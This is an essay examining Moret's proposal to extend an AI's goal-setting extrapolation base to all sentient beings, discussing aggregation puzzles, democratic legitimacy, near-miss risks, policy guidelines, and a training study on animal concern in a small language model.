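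### Predators and unfriendly aliens

Some animals want things that are terrible for others, so an AI that served foxes might seem to favour killing rabbits. Moret replies that the base would include the rabbits too, and that the wish to be free of unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. If an idealised fox rated hunting +5 and each of twenty rabbits rated it −10, the total would be −195. The fox might also not mind giving up hunting, as long as it was fed.

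This is convincing, but it suggests that SCEV would end predation. Moret expects that idealised animals would want something like the abolition of suffering in nature, and sees nothing wrong with intervening to achieve it. *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals?* describes what this might involve. Predators would need substitute food, tiny robots would have to stop well-fed cats from hunting, and fish that lay thousands of eggs would need birth control. Dearnaley thinks that a superintelligence with extremely advanced technology might manage it. People who love wild nature would lose much of what they love about it and would be heavily outvoted.

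The commenter simon imagined a huge alien civilisation whose members mildly dislike the existence of other species. They would never attack us, because they cooperate badly and none of them cares very much. Suppose 8 billion people each have a wish to live with a strength of 1,000, and 10 trillion aliens each have a wish for us to be gone with a strength of 1. The aliens' wishes would total 10 trillion and ours 8 trillion, so an AI that added up everyone's wishes would kill us once it found out about the aliens.

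Moret answered that the AI might be able to satisfy both sides, and that nobody knows whether such cases could arise or how likely they are. Moret also said that conflicts between powerful groups are a problem for CEV too. The comparison is fair, since a human majority could mildly dislike a small minority. But we know roughly what humans are like, whereas SCEV would include any sentient beings the AI could affect.

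Designers could deal with the aliens by ruling that no number of weak wishes can outweigh a strong one. This would also stop the ants from outvoting us, if each ant's interests are weak enough. Beings that suffer as intensely as humans would keep their protection, because their wishes are strong. But ants would lose most of theirs. No number of them could outweigh a strong human wish to fill other planets with wildlife, even though most of the animals there might be insects. Digital minds would have the same problem if the AI treated their wishes as weak because they might not be sentient.

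## Democratic legitimacy, practical risks and Moret's demands on AI companies

Building an AI based on SCEV looks undemocratic, even if engineers could make it work. Moret accepts that most humans would vote against an AI that took the interests of all sentient beings equally into account.

It is less clear how strongly people would object. Vinding, in *Making Our Concern for Non-Human Beings Common Knowledge*, cites a 2015 Gallup poll in which 32% of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. 62% thought animals deserve some protection, and only 3% thought they need little protection. The poll is old, and many of the 32% presumably still ate factory-farmed meat. A right to be free from harm is also much less than a share of control over the future. But the answers suggest a large majority might accept some protection for animals while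 rejecting equality.

The Montréal Declaration, a set of AI principles from 2017, came out of deliberations among citizens. Its first principle requires AI to permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings (Coghlan, Parker and Lederman, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, 2026). But the people who took part in this university consultation may not be typical, and they did not ask for animals to have any say in what an AI does.

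### Jerks and powerless humans

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection based on fairness. As Moret reports it, Yudkowsky argues that the programmers of a superintelligence should try not to be "jerks". Some people want animals in the extrapolation base and others don't, so programmers who include them side with the first group. But Yudkowsky thinks it would be jerkish to leave out humans who have no power over the decision. These might include children, people who have never heard of AI, and people whose disabilities prevent them from expressing a view.

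Moret replies with a principle from democratic theory, that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to have them represented. A superintelligence could affect pigs as much as people, so a vote among humans leaves out most of those affected. The case of powerless humans also makes Yudkowsky's position hard to defend. A baby can't bargain, protest or explain what it wants, and neither can a pig. If leaving out the baby is unfair because of what might happen to it, leaving out the pig seems unfair for the same reason.

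Moret also sees a tension in the case for a human-only base. If excluding animals is important, that is presumably because including them would change what the AI does. But then animals can't expect the AI to give their interests the same weight whether or not they are in the base. Yudkowsky also argues that a human-only base is simpler. Moret replies that extrapolating only one person's volition would be simpler still, but that this wouldn't make it a better choice.

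### Does being affected give someone a say?

A being's interests can count without giving it a claim to shape the AI's goals. Five-year-olds can't vote, although elections will affect them for longer than they affect most voters, and we expect adults to look after their interests. The principle Moret relies on requires representation, and a guardian can represent a child without anyone extrapolating the child's wishes.

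But humans would make poor guardians for animals under CEV. A sensible court would not choose a guardian who stood to profit from the child's unpaid labour, and under CEV humans would decide how much animals count while benefiting from whatever animals lose. This is a good reason to give animals some protection that humans cannot vote away. A fixed rule against severe suffering could do that without the risk that ants would outvote people. Moret makes a strong case that a human-only vote would be unfair to animals, but the case for replacing it with SCEV is weaker.

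If a vote of 8 billion humans lacks authority because it leaves out animals, a dozen engineers have even less authority to choose a different base. Moret says that whoever chooses the base should follow the best moral reasons, even unpopular ones, because past decision-makers who went by what was socially acceptable would have left out many humans. That is probably right, but decision-makers who thought hard about morality might have left them out too. Aristotle, for example, reasoned about slavery and concluded that some people were slaves by nature.

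Moret is now working on a paper with Eze Paez and Pablo Magaña about AI alignment and public justification, which is roughly the idea that people who live under a rule should be able to accept the reasons for it.

### Why a pact might include only humans

The pact that simon described, in which humans promise one another that nobody will be left out, also needs a clear boundary. Everyone knows who is human, and no living creature is halfway between a human and a chimpanzee. In simon's view, a wider pact covering "all sentient beings" would be less stable, because people could argue indefinitely about whether it included ants or chatbots.

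Including a few more humans also requires little compromise, because human wishes overlap so much, whereas non-humans might want almost anything. If digital minds one day become powerful enough to bargain with, people can make a deal with them then. Promising them a share in advance, whatever they turn out to want, would invite them to take over.

The boundary around humanity is clear today, but human minds running on computers would blur it, though simon thinks CEV could handle such cases as they came up. The plan to bargain later only helps minds that have something to bargain with, and a trillion suffering subprograms might never have any power. A pact can also be stable while being terrible for those outside it, as slave owners' agreements with one another were.

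Animals could still benefit from simon's pact, because its human members can set conditions. If the third of Americans who said that animals deserve the same protection as people meant it, and refused to cooperate on an AI without that protection, the others would have a practical reason to agree, especially if the AI could make meat without animals. How much the animals gained would depend on how hard their supporters bargained and whether the others lost patience.

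### Backlash and near misses

Moret takes that last danger seriously. Where some decision-makers already strongly prefer CEV, pursuing SCEV instead could leave animals worse off than not trying. For example, suppose five governments are about to build CEV together and one insists on including animals. The other four might agree, or they might leave, rush to finish their own AI, and permanently exclude animals from the base. Moret thinks a situation of this general kind is likely.

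The other main danger is a near miss, in which an AI is almost aligned with a good goal but fails in a way that is worse than a cruder failure. A mistake in the goal of an AI that makes paperclips may lead to too few or too many paperclips, but a mistake in a goal that refers to suffering can have worse results. If a programmer swaps a plus for a minus, the AI will pursue whatever it was supposed to avoid. With SCEV, this would be the opposite of what all sentient beings want. The same error in CEV would also be horrifying, but the AI would act against the wishes of far fewer beings.

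In another kind of near miss, the AI values digital minds and creates a great many of them, but fails to notice that some of the stranger ones are suffering. An AI with a less admirable goal would be less likely to create them. Moret's rule about newcomers gives some protection, but once the new minds exist, it relies on their own wishes to stop any suffering, so it cannot protect them if the AI cannot read those wishes.

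The risk of a near miss could cancel the gain from SCEV, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose CEV has a 1% chance of leading to astronomical suffering, and SCEV has a 0.1% chance if it works as intended. Choosing SCEV then reduces the risk by 0.9 percentage points. But suppose trying to build SCEV also adds some chance of a near miss ten times as bad as the outcome SCEV is meant to prevent. An added chance of 0.9% / 10 = 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100, would cancel the gain. If the near miss is only as bad as the original outcome, the added chance would have to be 0.9%, or about 1 in 110.

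Nobody can distinguish a 1 in 1,100 chance from a 1 in 11,000 chance for a machine that doesn't exist yet. Moret's case against CEV depends on taking small chances of astronomical suffering seriously, so small chances of a near miss should be taken seriously too. It is therefore reasonable for Moret to leave open whether anyone should try to build SCEV. Moret still thinks it helps to know what an ideal goal would look like, because designers may have to choose between compromises.

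### A basic concern for animals

Moret, Tse, Ziesche and Singer proposed one such compromise in a 2025 paper, for AI systems that companies are building now. They start from the premise that we should prevent harm to animals when this doesn't involve significant costs. AI systems may harm animals, and companies could reduce this harm at little cost by giving the systems a basic concern for animal welfare. They conclude that companies have strong moral reasons to do at least that much. Someone can accept this argument without thinking that a pig matters as much as a person, or that pigs should have any influence over the future, so most of Gallup's 62% could probably accept it.

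Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* (2026), which draws on the paper, gives examples of what a basic concern would involve. A self-driving vehicle would change its route to spare animals if this required minimal sacrifice. A system that plans production would avoid a process that increased suffering if there was a low-cost alternative. The charity contrasts this with strong alignment, in which an AI would accept large sacrifices in its other goals to protect sentient beings. It supports strong alignment as an ideal but thinks institutions and cultural habits make it difficult for now.

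Companies could use their existing training methods to make models take animals into account. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, the model revises its own answers to follow written principles. In deliberative alignment, it learns a set of rules and reasons about them before answering. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), Tse, Moret and their co-authors complain that none of these methods covers animals. But the methods are not inherently limited to humans. A company could tell its raters to mark down answers that recommend needless cruelty, or add a sentence about animals to the written principles.

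The 2025 paper also proposes low-cost policies for companies and governments. Animal Ethics has its own list, which includes independent audits of how AI affects sentient beings and tests of whether a model can be provoked into recommending something that increases suffering.

Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker replied in 2026 that a basic concern is sometimes not enough. In the farm example, an AI with a basic concern for animals would give the pig a yard if that raised the farm's costs by 1%, but it could leave the pig in the crate if the yard raised them by 30%. Farmers keep animals in crates and cages largely because it saves money, so a basic concern could leave some of the worst practices in place. This may not matter much for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it would for a system that runs a pig farm.

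Moret, Singer, Tse and Ziesche largely agreed. They had asked only for language models to have a basic concern for animals because that seemed practical, not because they thought animals deserve no more, and they accepted that the right level of concern depends on what an AI is for. They also argued for what Moret calls an "incrementalist requirement", under which developers should go beyond a basic concern as this becomes feasible and desirable.

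The requirement makes their position more consistent, since there is no obvious reason to stop at cheap measures if animals matter for their own sake. But it may also make the position harder to accept, because a company that agrees to a cheap rule today might worry that much more expensive ones will follow. The democratic objection would also apply again at each further step. If "desirable" means that people want the next step, progress will stop where public support does. If it means only that there is a good moral argument for that step, developers could once again overrule the public.

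### What regulators and companies have done

Guidelines on AI rarely mention animals. Coghlan and colleagues point out that the G20's guidelines do not, Microsoft's and Google's typically do not, and Australia's refer to the environment instead. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also leaves animals out. But the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts wrote in 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, gives risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of the systemic risks companies should look for. The experts added this after people urged them to cover risks to animals, and Moret contributed to those efforts. The reference is very brief and does not name animals. Coghlan and colleagues think voluntary guidelines can have a modest positive effect.

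Moret's ten-page brief with Jeff Sebo proposes commitments on animal and AI welfare that AI companies could add to their constitutions, or model specifications. Some AI companies write these documents to describe the values and behaviour they intend a model to have. Moret and Sebo want models to consider risks to the welfare of everyone affected while remaining honest, helpful, harmless and safe. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that companies train these documents directly into their models and give the documents final authority over other instructions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents of this kind.

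Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models refers to the welfare of animals and all sentient beings, as Animal Ethics noted in March 2026. Moret does not list this among their own contributions. Animal Ethics calls the reference a limited step but sees it as evidence that companies can include the interests of these beings in alignment. The reference shows that a company is willing to write those interests down, but it will help animals only if training makes the model act on them.

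Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested two ways of training a model to care about animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, on about 2,500 invented documents, such as institutional reports, in which concern for animals went along with good results. The documents contained no statement that the model should care about animals. The researchers trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

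They then gave both copies 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife management and unfamiliar species. Another language model marked each answer as a pass or a fail on up to 13 points, including whether it acknowledged evidence that animals feel pain and whether it suggested ways to reduce harm. The test, originally called the Animal Harm Benchmark, is now called ANIMA. Brazilek and Tidmarsh repeated the test after further training both copies on ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

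| Ordinary examples added | Score after training on documents | Score after training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on the documents gave a large advantage at first, but it shrank quickly and had almost disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary examples. Companies use far more ordinary training than this, though they could also use far more documents about animals. The copy trained on documents also learned from about 27 times as much relevant text, which may partly explain its initial advantage.

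The second copy's 11-point rise is also odd, because its training had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the score rose because the two sets of questions and answers were structured differently. In a separate test, ordinary training raised an untrained model's score from about 10% to between 17% and 20%. So the benchmark probably measures skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have also not yet checked whether human experts would agree with the language model's marks.

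Moret was not an author of the study, but contributed to AnimalHarmBench 2.0, a benchmark for how language models reason about animal welfare.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also gave a short test of compassion towards humans to a model trained on the animal documents, which never mentioned humans. That model scored higher than one trained on documents about urban density. The training caused no significant change on tests of power-seeking, resistance to misuse or general ability. This supports the 2025 paper's claim that a basic concern for animals can have little downside, at least in a small model that only has to write about what it would do.
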